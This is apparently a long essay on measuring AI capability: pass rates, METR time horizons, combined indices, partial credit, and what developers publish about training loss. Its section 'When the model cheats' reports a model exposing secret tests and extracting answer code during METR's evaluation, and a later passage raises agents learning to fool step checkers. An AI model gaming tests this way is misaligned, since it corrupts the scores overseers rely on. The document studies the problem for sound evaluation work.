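A pass rate over many attempts is the most direct substitute for log-likelihood. On a single task, it can rise from 20% to 30% while a one-attempt result stays at "fail", so with enough attempts it serves as a continuous metric. This requires independent attempts with the same time and token limits, and a grader that recognises correct results.

Lambert's figures from the development of Olmo 3 show how much repetition helps. The standard deviation between runs was 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test that had also been noisy, averaging ten attempts per problem reduced the standard deviation to 0.29 points.

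Cost limits how many times an agent can attempt each task. Lambert estimates that a thorough run of a modern agent test suite costs more than $100,000. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, normally runs six attempts per task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has a 94% chance of failing all six. PassUntil allows up to 100,000 attempts per question, which is impractical when each attempt takes hours.

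An agent's pass rate also depends on the system around the model, including the *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its context. In one environment of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers built by hand. According to Lambert, making the time limits on Terminal-Bench 2 three to five times longer raised GPT-5.2's score by 6 to 15 points. Repeating the task 100 times would measure each score more precisely, but scores obtained with different harnesses or time limits still would not be comparable.

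### Time horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, which turns pass-or-fail results into a length of time. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. It doesn't measure how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

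METR pays professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate. The agent attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a curve that relates success to task length.

The curve assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length t rises:

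ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − β × ln t

At a success rate of 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so ln t = a/β. If h stands for this task length, the formula becomes

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

and solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × ((1 − p) ÷ p)^(1/β)

A program finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

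The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first time horizons for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. If success follows a logistic curve in the log of task length, then in minutes 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β), so β = ln 4 ÷ ln(289/27) = 0.585. The predicted success rate on a two-hour task is then 1 ÷ (1 + (120/289)^0.585), or about 63%.

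| Task length for a human | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 10 minutes | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by only a third, so the 50% and 80% horizons are far apart. The 50% horizon was METR's highest so far, while the 80% horizon was about the same as for older models. A headline with only the 50% horizon would suggest much more progress than one with only the 80% horizon.

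The 63% is an average over tasks of that length, not the agent's chance of success on any particular one. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user whose task is in the second group can't get a solution by trying again.

Extending the curve to high success rates is risky. The formula gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, but METR doesn't report horizons at 99%. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

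### What can move a time horizon

A model's fitted time horizon can fall when its results improve. In March, METR (2026) replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on every task under 15 minutes with successes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve assigns a very low probability to failure on very easy tasks, so a handful of such failures had flattened the original fit. A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length and 80% at a shorter one. With the easy failures gone, the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours.

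METR had already corrected a mistake that flattened all the curves, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower them by up to another 35% and raise some 80% horizons by as much as 100%.

The choice of tasks matters even more. The suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the change came from the five machine-learning research tasks in RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects the drop occurred simply because a few tasks can change the estimate this much.

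The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are the most likely to have been overestimated by chance, so this error probably inflates the highest horizons.

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, so METR had little evidence about where it would start to fail. METR now treats any horizon above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update published in November, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's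 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A horizon also applies only to work like the tasks in the suite. Most of these are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic grading. The people timed on them had little background in the project, so an eight-hour task is closer to what a new contractor would do in a day than to what an experienced employee would. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the idea to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, with less detailed data. METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

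### When the model cheats

All these measures depend on what counts as a success, and capable agents make this harder to decide. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. For example, the model hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

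| How METR scores attempts with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be false. Scoring it as a success assumes that finding the hidden tests is as good as writing the program. Leaving it out assumes that the remaining attempts are representative. In this case they weren't, because several of the most informative long tasks had no attempts left. The resulting interval extended up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

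METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of earlier models. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A developer that publishes a horizon therefore needs to publish the cheating rate and say how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The same applies to an ordinary pass rate, although the consequences are easier to see on a chart of horizons.

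### Indices that combine benchmarks

A single benchmark eventually becomes too easy to separate the best models. The research institute Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses an S-shaped curve for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI fits the same kind of curve as METR, but it estimates difficulty from the models' scores instead of human working times. It estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together. Models don't all need results on the same tests, as long as enough tests overlap.

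Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160, and each have a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 has an expected score of 73% on the first and 27% on the second. At 155, the expected scores are 82% and 38%. The index can keep rising after the easier benchmark reaches its ceiling, provided the harder one still separates the models.

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. If a new model is much better at programming but no better at anything else, the index will show a moderate general improvement. Index points also have no natural unit, so a reader needs the difficulty and slope of a particular benchmark to convert a five-point gain into tasks solved. An index also can't correct for inconsistent inputs, such as scores for which one developer used a better harness or more generous marking.

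Time horizons and combined indices are useful for following progress over several years. Both are computed from finished benchmark results, so they are not continuous metrics in the sense that log-likelihood is. If every attempt at a task fails, a model that nearly solved it gets the same result as one that made no progress.

### Partial credit and completed steps

Partial credit can separate those two models. An evaluator divides a task into weighted parts and adds up the weights of the parts the agent completed. This assumes that someone can list the parts in advance and that the weights reflect their value or difficulty. An agent that finds an unexpected route to the goal may miss some of the listed parts, so the evaluator also needs a rule for scoring such cases.

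Readers can easily confuse partial credit with full completion. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, Yuan and colleagues (June 2026) report a full-completion score of 20.6% for one model. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but that score includes partial credit.

The gap of 52 points doesn't show which model completes more tasks. If a finished task earns full credit, a model's full-completion rate can be anywhere from zero to its partial score. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% could come from finishing 72.6% of the tasks and getting nothing on the rest, or from getting 72.6% of the credit on every task and finishing none. The other model's partial score could be anything from 20.6% to nearly 100%. To compare the models, readers need the partial score and the full-completion rate for both.

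The UK's AI Security Institute (April 2026) reports both kinds of result for a test in which a complete attack on a simulated computer network takes 32 steps. It gives the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that completed all 32. The second number is necessary because very different models can have the same average. A model that always stops after step 16 averages 16 steps, and so does one that completes all 32 steps in half of its attempts and no steps in the others.

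The average number of steps completed treats all steps as equal, although one may take a person five minutes and the next five hours. If an agent must finish each step before trying the next and fails step 17, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have done the 15 steps that follow. Publishing how many attempts stopped at each step would show readers where agents get stuck. The evaluator could also start some attempts just after a difficult step and report those results separately.

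### Measuring improvement instead of completion

Some tasks have no natural point of completion, so any pass mark would be arbitrary. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used this contest to measure an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. At smaller budgets, the agent achieves more for the same money.

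METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours on each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run, enough to buy an improvement of about 4% at the human rate. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

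This metric can register small improvements on a single task and includes the cost of computing. But it depends on an uncertain estimate of human effort, based on interviews with two contributors and the judgement of an AI model. The metric also comes from one contest, in which the agents started from an already highly optimised program. It is sensible to use such a narrow measure alongside others, as METR (2026) did in September when it included a budget-limited version of the speedrun as one of five tasks in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

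Other open-ended work still needs human judges. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Rating each design's quality could show whether newer models were getting closer to a useful one, but only if judges agreed on the ratings and didn't know which model had produced which design.

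### When partial progress informs and when it misleads

Partial progress is most informative when the completion rate is close to zero and every successful attempt has to pass through the same steps. If an agent's average on such a task rises from 4 steps to 20, it has become better at the early part of the work, even if it still never finishes. This doesn't show when the first completion will come, because the remaining steps may be much harder.

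For dangerous tasks, it also matters that someone may be helping the agent. Suppose an agent completes 20 of 32 steps and always fails at step 21. A person who can do that step could take over briefly and then hand the work back. A completion rate of zero would seriously understate what the two could do together.

Partial scores mislead when easy steps earn much of the credit. An agent might score 40% on every task just by opening the right program and finding the right file. Evaluators can check for this by running a much weaker model, or a simple script that performs only those steps. If either also scores 40%, that part of the score isn't evidence of skill.

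An agent can also earn a high partial score while leaving things worse than if it had done nothing. Half of a draft report may save someone an afternoon, but an agent that moves half of a company's customer records and then stops may leave both databases unusable. For a task like the record migration, the headline result should include both the completion rate and how often the agent caused damage.

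Wei's worry about incentives also applies here. If a developer rewards an agent for each completed step during training, the agent may learn to pursue the easy ones or to fool the program that checks them. Its partial score would then rise without the agent finishing more tasks. Publishing the completion rate from the same attempts would reveal this, and publishing results for each task would let readers distinguish near misses from attempts that barely got past the setup.

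## What developers publish

Training a model consists of lowering its training loss, so every developer already knows this number and can publish it without extra measurement. Many developers also test checkpoints during a run and use continuous metrics to choose between datasets, so they know far more about a model than its final benchmark scores show. Reports on base models are the best place to see how much of this they release, because system cards describe finished models, for which pretraining loss is much less meaningful.

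### Olmo 3's two test suites

The Allen Institute for AI has released one of the fullest records. Its report, *Olmo 3*, describes OlmoBaseEval, a collection of 43 tasks for base models. The Base Easy suite, for models with fewer than about 1 billion parameters, measures the bits per byte (BPB) of the correct answers. The Base Main suite, for larger models, measures accuracy on multiple-choice questions and pass rates on mathematics and code. For most short written answers, it uses an F1 score, which gives partial credit for words that match the reference.

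The Olmo team based this split on tests of 25 small models from Bhagia and colleagues' work and 70 open models from other developers. Training compute for these models ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations. The largest models the team trained from scratch to compare datasets had 1 billion parameters and used 100 billion training tokens. The Main suite was still too hard to show improvement at that size, but the Easy suite showed it in models with only 190 million parameters.

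The team then used the Easy suite to choose Olmo 3's training data. It trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens from a different mixture of sources, and measured their BPB on every task. It fitted a regression for each task to predict the BPB of untried mixtures, and looked for the mixture with the lowest predicted average BPB.

A continuous metric needs a reference answer, and some benchmarks don't have one. For programming problems in 16 languages, the team had OpenAI's o4-mini write the solutions. BPB on those problems therefore depends partly on how closely a model's code resembles o4-mini's. This probably matters little when a developer compares its own small models, but these scores would be a poor basis for ranking models from different companies.

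The team also measured how well its models predicted real conversations with users, without rewarding them for picking up a chatbot's style. It briefly fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on about 5% of a set of conversations, enough for the model to learn the format but little new knowledge. Tokens that became much more probable after fine-tuning mostly reflected style, so the team excluded them and computed perplexity on the rest.

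For the Main suite, the team measured noise over the last 50 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and signal across ten outside models with similar training compute. It then replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where it could. It dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to switch between answering mostly yes and mostly no. It kept CruxEval, a test of predicting what code will do, but left it out of the code average because it added too much noise.

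For each benchmark, the team gave every model the largest number of attempts per problem that let the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 finish within 30 minutes on one GPU. This allowed 32 attempts on HumanEval but only 8 on GSM8K. The report lists these numbers, the sampling temperature and the token limit so that outsiders can repeat the tests.

Even so, the tables comparing the finished base models with competing models contain only accuracy, F1 and pass rates. The team uses BPB in charts to explain its decisions. Readers who want both BPB and one of these scores for the same model and benchmark have to compute the BPB themselves, which is possible because the weights and evaluation code are public.

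Those tables do include results for the same questions in two formats. On CoQA, Gemma 3 27B gets an F1 score of 12.4 when it writes its answers and 95.8% when it chooses from a list. Olmo 3 32B gets 74.1 and 96.4%, so a reader who saw only the scores for written answers would badly underestimate Gemma. The team created the multiple-choice versions because the lists of accepted answers were often incomplete, so graders marked correct answers wrong.

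### Scores at each stage, and repeated runs

*Olmo 3* also gives scores after each of the three stages of base-model training. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 23.5 on mathematics after pretraining, 59.8 after midtraining and 54.4 after long-document training. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4, 69.7 and 61.4 after the same stages, so both models' scores fell in the last stage but stayed above their pretraining level.

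The same table covers the training stages of Apertus, Marin and K2-V2, three other projects that had released their checkpoints. It shows, for instance, that a late stage raised Marin 8B's average mathematics score from 11.2 to 40.5.

Repeating pretraining would have been too expensive at this scale, but the team ran the 32-billion-parameter model's midtraining twice with different seeds. The two runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 on mathematics, and 38.4 and 39.3 on code. The team published both results and averaged the two models' weights, which raised the mathematics score to 69.7. Two runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation, but the differences between them suggest that a one-point lead could come from the choice of seed.

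The standard deviation of 1.48 points that Lambert cites for GPQA is an average over 14 models, which the team tested three times each. The report publishes this average for every benchmark, and for MMLU it was only 0.22. Two of the report's tables give different GPQA scores for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, 57.5 and 56.7. Because the report includes the standard deviation, readers can see that the gap is probably ordinary variation between runs rather than a mistake.

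The team used between 10% and 20% of its compute for evaluation while developing the recipe for its reasoning models.

The loss curves come with the learning-rate schedule, and the report states that training made one pass over the mixture. On its own, that statement could mislead readers, because the mixture itself contains repeated text. The available web pages about mathematics came to 34.1 billion tokens, but the mixture contains 152 billion tokens from them, so the model saw the average page more than four times. Training loss on those pages will be lower than loss on fresh text. They make up less than 3% of the mixture, and the report gives both token counts, so readers can allow for the repetition.

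### Building on open records

The Allen Institute for AI had already released training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints with OLMo 2, the previous generation, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The OLMo 2 team also held back some benchmarks until the models were finished, and argued that all developers should do this and name the benchmarks. Otherwise a developer may gradually tune a model to the tests it tracks. The team found that most of its gains carried over to the unseen benchmarks, but said it could not guarantee that other developers had not used those benchmarks during development.

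Public evaluation code lets others reuse the same tests. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a report on a later model in the family, compares models from several developers on OlmoBaseEval. For mathematics, code and three kinds of question answering, its averages for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model are within 0.2 points of those in the original report. This agreement is reassuring because changing the prompt or answer format can change a score substantially.

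*ArchSpace* (2026) scored two models on the Main suite before and after midtraining. The first, with the Qwen3.5 architecture, rose from 27.9 to 46.3, and the second, with the Olmo 3 architecture, rose from 26.2 to 40.5. The second model used about 16% less compute, so the paper analyses the change within each model and does not treat the gap between them as a fair comparison. The input limit also rose from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens between the two tests, which may account for a little of the gain.

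Developers now publish open records for large models as well as small ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The K2 team released the data, the code, the logs of 58 runs, and 380 checkpoints from all stages of training. It trained four of the models on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe, and two pairs of them received identical batches of text. Outsiders can therefore compare sizes and architectures without worrying that the data changed too.

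The team reports that those four models follow nearly identical normalised loss curves. In the usual version of this test, researchers divide the loss at each point by the run's final loss and plot it against the share of training completed. If the curves coincide, the training settings have probably scaled well from small models to large ones. Normalising removes the level of the loss, so the chart alone can't show how much better the larger models predict text. Readers can get that from the logs, but to include the smallest model they would need to convert the losses to bits per byte, because its tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens and the others have about 251,000.

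*K2-Horizon* states at the front that two of the smaller models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on HLE, a test of expert knowledge, come from later checkpoints than the other scores. This note would be worth copying, because without it readers would assume that the same weights produced every score in the row.

### Loss curves as evidence of a healthy run

Several other developers publish training loss to show that a run was stable. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese company StepFun, shows the pretraining loss curve from the start until the learning rate begins its final decline. The curve has a single spike, which is good evidence that the company's methods for preventing failures worked. But loss usually drops further as the learning rate declines, so the chart omits the value that would best describe the finished base model.

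*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), from the software company JetBrains, shows how much explanation a loss curve may need. Unusual sequences, such as one token repeated for the entire length of the input, caused two early spikes. Later, the curve dipped 16 times in each phase of training. JetBrains traced the dips to duplicate documents at about the same place in each of 16 blocks of data. The loss fell because the model had already been trained on the same text, though an outsider might have mistaken the dips for bursts of learning. The curve also shifts where the mixture of data changes.

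Training loss can be hard to compare even between two versions of the same model if their training data differed. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes LilMoo, a small Hindi model trained with two recipes. The loss fell steadily in the version trained on a single mixture of data, but it jumped in the other version whenever the mixture changed between stages, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. The final training losses therefore can't show which recipe was better. Measuring both versions' loss on the same Hindi text could, provided neither had trained on it.

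Nvidia uses loss to test explanations for training problems. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that training diverged, meaning that the loss began to rise. Most of the training used 4-bit numbers, so low precision was an obvious possible cause. Nvidia's engineers took checkpoints at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued training each one with 16-bit numbers. After another 74 billion tokens, the 4-bit and 16-bit training losses differed by 0.33%, 0.34% and 0.03%. The 16-bit run from the last checkpoint also diverged, so either low precision was not the cause or it was too late for higher precision to fix the problem.

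A company could have withheld this information without hurting its benchmark rankings. It is valuable to other developers because a failed run of this size is very expensive. It is much less useful to prospective users, because a 0.3% difference in training loss doesn't obviously correspond to a difference in how well the model performs tasks.

Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports both loss and benchmark accuracy for a switch to higher numerical precision. Near the end of pretraining, at 19 trillion tokens, the engineers copied the model and continued training the copy at higher precision. Its loss improved, but none of the benchmarks showed a lasting gain in accuracy, so Nvidia kept the lower-precision format. Someone who saw only the loss would have recommended the switch. Higher precision may still have helped slightly, since benchmark noise could easily hide a small gain. BPB on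 the correct answers might have shown whether it did.

*Reversible Foundations* (2026) relies most heavily on loss. It describes training a 120-billion-parameter model on a single machine with eight GPUs, and it bases every claim about capability on held-out loss curves, with no benchmark table. The released checkpoint had an average training loss of 1.78 over its last 100 steps. If that figure is in nats, as is usual, the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 17%. Readers can't tell from these losses whether the model can do a specific task, such as adding two numbers. The curves do support the report's main claim, that a model this large can be trained on so little hardware.

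### Benchmark tables

Reports on widely used open models often rely on benchmark tables for their main comparisons. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) evaluates the Qwen3 base models on 15 benchmarks. The Qwen team concludes from these results that its sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, can match dense models trained on the same data while using a fifth as many active parameters. Held-out loss would be a natural second test of this claim because the training data was the same, and it would show a small difference that equal benchmark averages could hide.

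Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) compares base models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters with similar models from Google and Alibaba, and with the larger Mistral model used as their teacher. It reports that performance rises smoothly with size. Readers can check this at four sizes, which is better than a single score for the largest model, but the gaps between sizes are wide.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives scores for two model sizes at several levels of reasoning effort, so readers can see how much the results depend on longer reasoning. The smaller model scores well below the larger one on factual knowledge, but at its highest reasoning effort it beats the previous best open model on code and mathematical reasoning.

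*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) includes the usual table of benchmark scores, but also charts the bits per byte of three of DeepSeek's own base models on held-out text. The company describes the new base model's knowledge, reasoning and coding as comparable to those of its much larger predecessor, V4-Pro, and claims improvements of 5% to 10% on held-out evaluations. The chart leaves out API-only models, since outsiders usually can't obtain the probabilities those models assign to text.

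Among commercial developers in this survey, DeepSeek comes closest to publishing a continuous metric alongside accuracy. But it measures the two on different text, so readers can't see whether the model became more confident in the right answers on the benchmarks. They can see whether better scores came with better prediction in general, which gives some protection against a developer tuning its model to the tests.

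Publishing a loss curve is less useful than publishing the numbers behind it. Meta published LLaMA's losses as charts, so Du and colleagues had to read the values off them.

The table shows what some of these reports publish about loss and what readers can learn from it.

| Developer | Document | Evidence on loss | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute for AI | *Olmo 3*, December 2025 | Training curves and logs, BPB in charts | How loss and skill changed over training |
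| StepFun | *Step 3.5 Flash*, February 2026 | Training curve before the final decline | Whether the run was stable |
| LilMoo team | *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, March 2026 | Training curves and logs for two recipes | Stability, but not which recipe is better |
| Nvidia | *Nemotron 3 Super*, April 2026 | Effect of higher precision on loss and accuracy | Whether lower loss brought better scores |
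| JetBrains | *Mellum2 Technical Report*, May 2026 | Training curves with causes of the spikes | Faults in the data |
| Nvidia | *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, June 2026 | Training loss from three checkpoints | Whether low precision caused the divergence |
| Independent project | *Reversible Foundations*, June 2026 | Held-out curves, no benchmark table | That the training method works |
| DeepSeek | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, September 2026 | BPB of three base models on held-out text | Whether newer models predict text better |
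| MBZUAI | *K2-Horizon*, November 2026 | Normalised curves, logs of 58 runs | Effects of size and architecture |

Training curves are far more common in these reports than continuous scores on benchmark questions. Most of the curves help other engineers judge whether a method is safe to copy. Only a few reports let a reader connect loss to what a model can do.

### Finished models and system cards

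A system card accompanies a model that has been through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and its readers want to know what the model can do and what risks it brings. Instead of pretraining loss, it can report the number of attempts per task, how much scores vary between runs, partial credit for unfinished work and the scores of earlier checkpoints.

Developers of open models have shown that all of these are practical. The Olmo team gives its reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem on the AIME mathematics contest, 10 on code benchmarks and one on most others. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, every result is the mean of three runs. The team also reports scores after each of the three stages of post-training, which shows where the gains came from. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 37.0 after the first stage,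 34.4 after the second and 47.6 after the third, reinforcement learning. Another three weeks of reinforcement learning raised the score to 68.1.

In that last case, the score rose by 20 points while the base model and its loss stayed the same, which is a good reason to test checkpoints after pretraining too. A safety team that tested only the earlier release could not have predicted the improvement from the pretraining record.

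The K2 team describes how its models' behaviour as agents changed between training stages, and includes an audit of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a good score by exploiting the scoring system. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports performance at different levels of reasoning effort and with different agent software. Readers need to know both the effort level and the software before comparing pass rates.

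OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 included a coding forecast and a chart of the final loss of GPT-4 and smaller models on a collection of the company's own code. An early system card, released with the report, covered risks. The loss chart shows that OpenAI could predict how well GPT-4 would model code, but it doesn't show which risky tasks the model could do.

For closed models, some of the most useful detail comes from outside evaluators, such as METR's three ways of scoring GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and the AI Security Institute's counts of completed steps. A developer could publish the same information in its system card, using results from tests it had already run, without revealing anything about how it trained the model.

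Publishing every step at which an agent failed to build a weapon or break into a network could help someone work out which steps they need to supply themselves. The agent's average progress and completion rate are less sensitive, so a developer could publish those and give the full breakdown to a government institute.

### Should developers disclose loss?

A company that keeps its training loss private may be protecting commercial secrets. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training compute, how its dataset was built and its training method, citing competition and safety. A detailed loss curve might reveal some of this, such as how much text the model saw, when the data mixture changed and how efficiently the company trains.

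A single final value gives away much less. Suppose a rival knows that a model has 7 billion parameters and a loss of 1.75, and that its corpus follows the formula that Qin and colleagues fitted to small models:

1.75 = 1.35 + 205/(7 × 10⁹)^0.283 + 16,597/D^0.435

Solving for D gives about 2.7 trillion training tokens. But the answer would be about 2 trillion if the loss were 0.01 higher, and about 4 trillion if it were 0.01 lower. The rival would also need the right constants for the company's private corpus and a good guess at the model's size. I doubt an estimate this rough would help a rival much when it can already test the finished model.

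Developers can disclose loss without revealing how much compute a run used. OpenAI did this by plotting loss against compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could still see the trend. But outsiders couldn't check the result because they didn't have the test text. A company could use public text instead and still report only relative compute.

DeepSeek competes for customers and still publishes bits per byte (BPB), so commercial secrecy doesn't always prevent disclosure. But the most complete records come from a non-profit institute and a university, which have less to lose by publishing. Nvidia has a reason to be open about training problems because it sells the chips that other developers train on.

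A second objection is that the number would mean little to most readers. The loss of 1.78 in *Reversible Foundations* and the misleading dips that JetBrains found both support this. A journalist could easily mistake a change of dataset for a breakthrough. The sensible response is to publish the loss with an explanation and benchmark scores from the same checkpoints, as Nvidia did in its precision test. Researchers who know how to use the figures would benefit, and other readers could ignore them.

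Raw training losses from two different developers aren't comparable, but bits per byte (BPB) measured on the same held-out text is much more comparable. Losses can also be compared within one family of models, such as DeepSeek's, to see whether the new version is better than the old one.

Outsiders already make such comparisons for open models. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well base models compress text, which is another way of expressing bits per byte. It keeps changing the text so that developers can't train on it in advance. Lower scores are better. Qwen3.5's 4-billion-parameter base model scores 6.98 overall, compared with 7.15 for the corresponding Qwen3 model. Outsiders need the models' weights to make these comparisons, but they don't need loss figures from the developer.

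A single overall score can also hide differences between models. Qwen3.5-2B and the older, slightly smaller Qwen3-1.7B both score 7.75 overall, but each does better than the other on some kinds of text. Publishing results for each kind of text would show these differences and let readers look at the kinds closest to the skill they care about, though a good score would still not guarantee that skill.

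Anyone can measure the held-out loss of an open base model, so the developer's own figure adds little. Outsiders usually can't measure the loss of a closed model, so disclosure would add the most information there, but developers of closed models also have the strongest commercial reasons not to disclose it. A small first step would be for developers to publish each new base model's held-out bits per byte (BPB) on a named public text.

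## What reporting standards ask for

Several research groups have written standards for reporting AI evaluations. These mostly cover how a test was run, including the model, prompts and settings. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short card for each model that lists its benchmarks with the metric, prompting method and score. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a separate project, combines published results from many sources in a public database and flags missing information. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) proposes VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law.

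| | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards | VERSIO-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of metric | Names the metric for each score | Makes the metric part of each result's label | No item |
| Uncertainty | No field | Flags scores that differ by more than 5%, ignoring sampling variance | Asks for the number of runs per question |
| Scores during training | No field | No flag | No item |
| Loss | No field | No flag | No item |

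A developer could therefore complete an EvalCard, avoid every Evaluation Cards warning and address all the VERSIO-AI items without publishing a continuous metric or a training record.

### Naming the metric

Readers can't interpret a pair of metrics if the report doesn't name them. The EvalCards team used public documents to try to fill in its card for three models. For an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2, the team found the metric for all nine capability benchmarks, though it often had to look in the papers that introduced them. The metric is missing for 6 of 11 results on the Qwen3 card and for all 13 on the Gemini Flash 2.0 card.

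Most of the unstated metrics are probably forms of accuracy, but some are not. The Gemini card gives a score of 39.2 on CoVoST2, a speech translation test. This is probably a BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, but readers could mistake it for a percentage of correct answers.

The Qwen3 card may contain a different error. Its title names the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, but it includes scores for instruction following and tool use, which developers usually test after further training. If the scores belong to the later model, the error shows that matching a score to a model is hard even for researchers studying the problem.

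The Evaluation Cards database gives every score a path with up to five levels: the benchmark family, any composite index it belongs to, the benchmark, the subset of questions and the metric. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is accuracy on the advanced questions of MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Because the metric has its own level, the database could hold both accuracy and bits per byte for the same model and questions, so developers could publish both without waiting for a new format.

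*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers from 1981 to 2024, cites a 2008 proposal to use complementary metrics together. The review sorts the papers' criticisms into 22 concerns and provides a checklist question for each. One question is what evidence connects improvements in a metric to practical usefulness or performance on other tasks. Anyone who publishes bits per byte should answer this for their benchmark, because the metric helps much more on some benchmarks than on others. Papers on this concern made up 8.5% of the review's sample up to 2021 but 2.5% from 2022 to 2024.

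### Reporting uncertainty

The same review compared its 22 concerns with the checklists that researchers complete when they submit papers to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The ACL checklist addresses 8 of the concerns and the NeurIPS checklist addresses 6. Both ask about statistical reliability, but neither asks authors to justify their sample size or statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference). An author could therefore report a correct error bar for a 100-question test without considering whether 100 questions were enough.

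None of the papers the review sampled from 2022 to 2024 focused on the reliability of statistical tests. This is probably due more to the choice of sample than to a lack of such work in the field, since *Adding Error Bars to Evals* came out in 2024.

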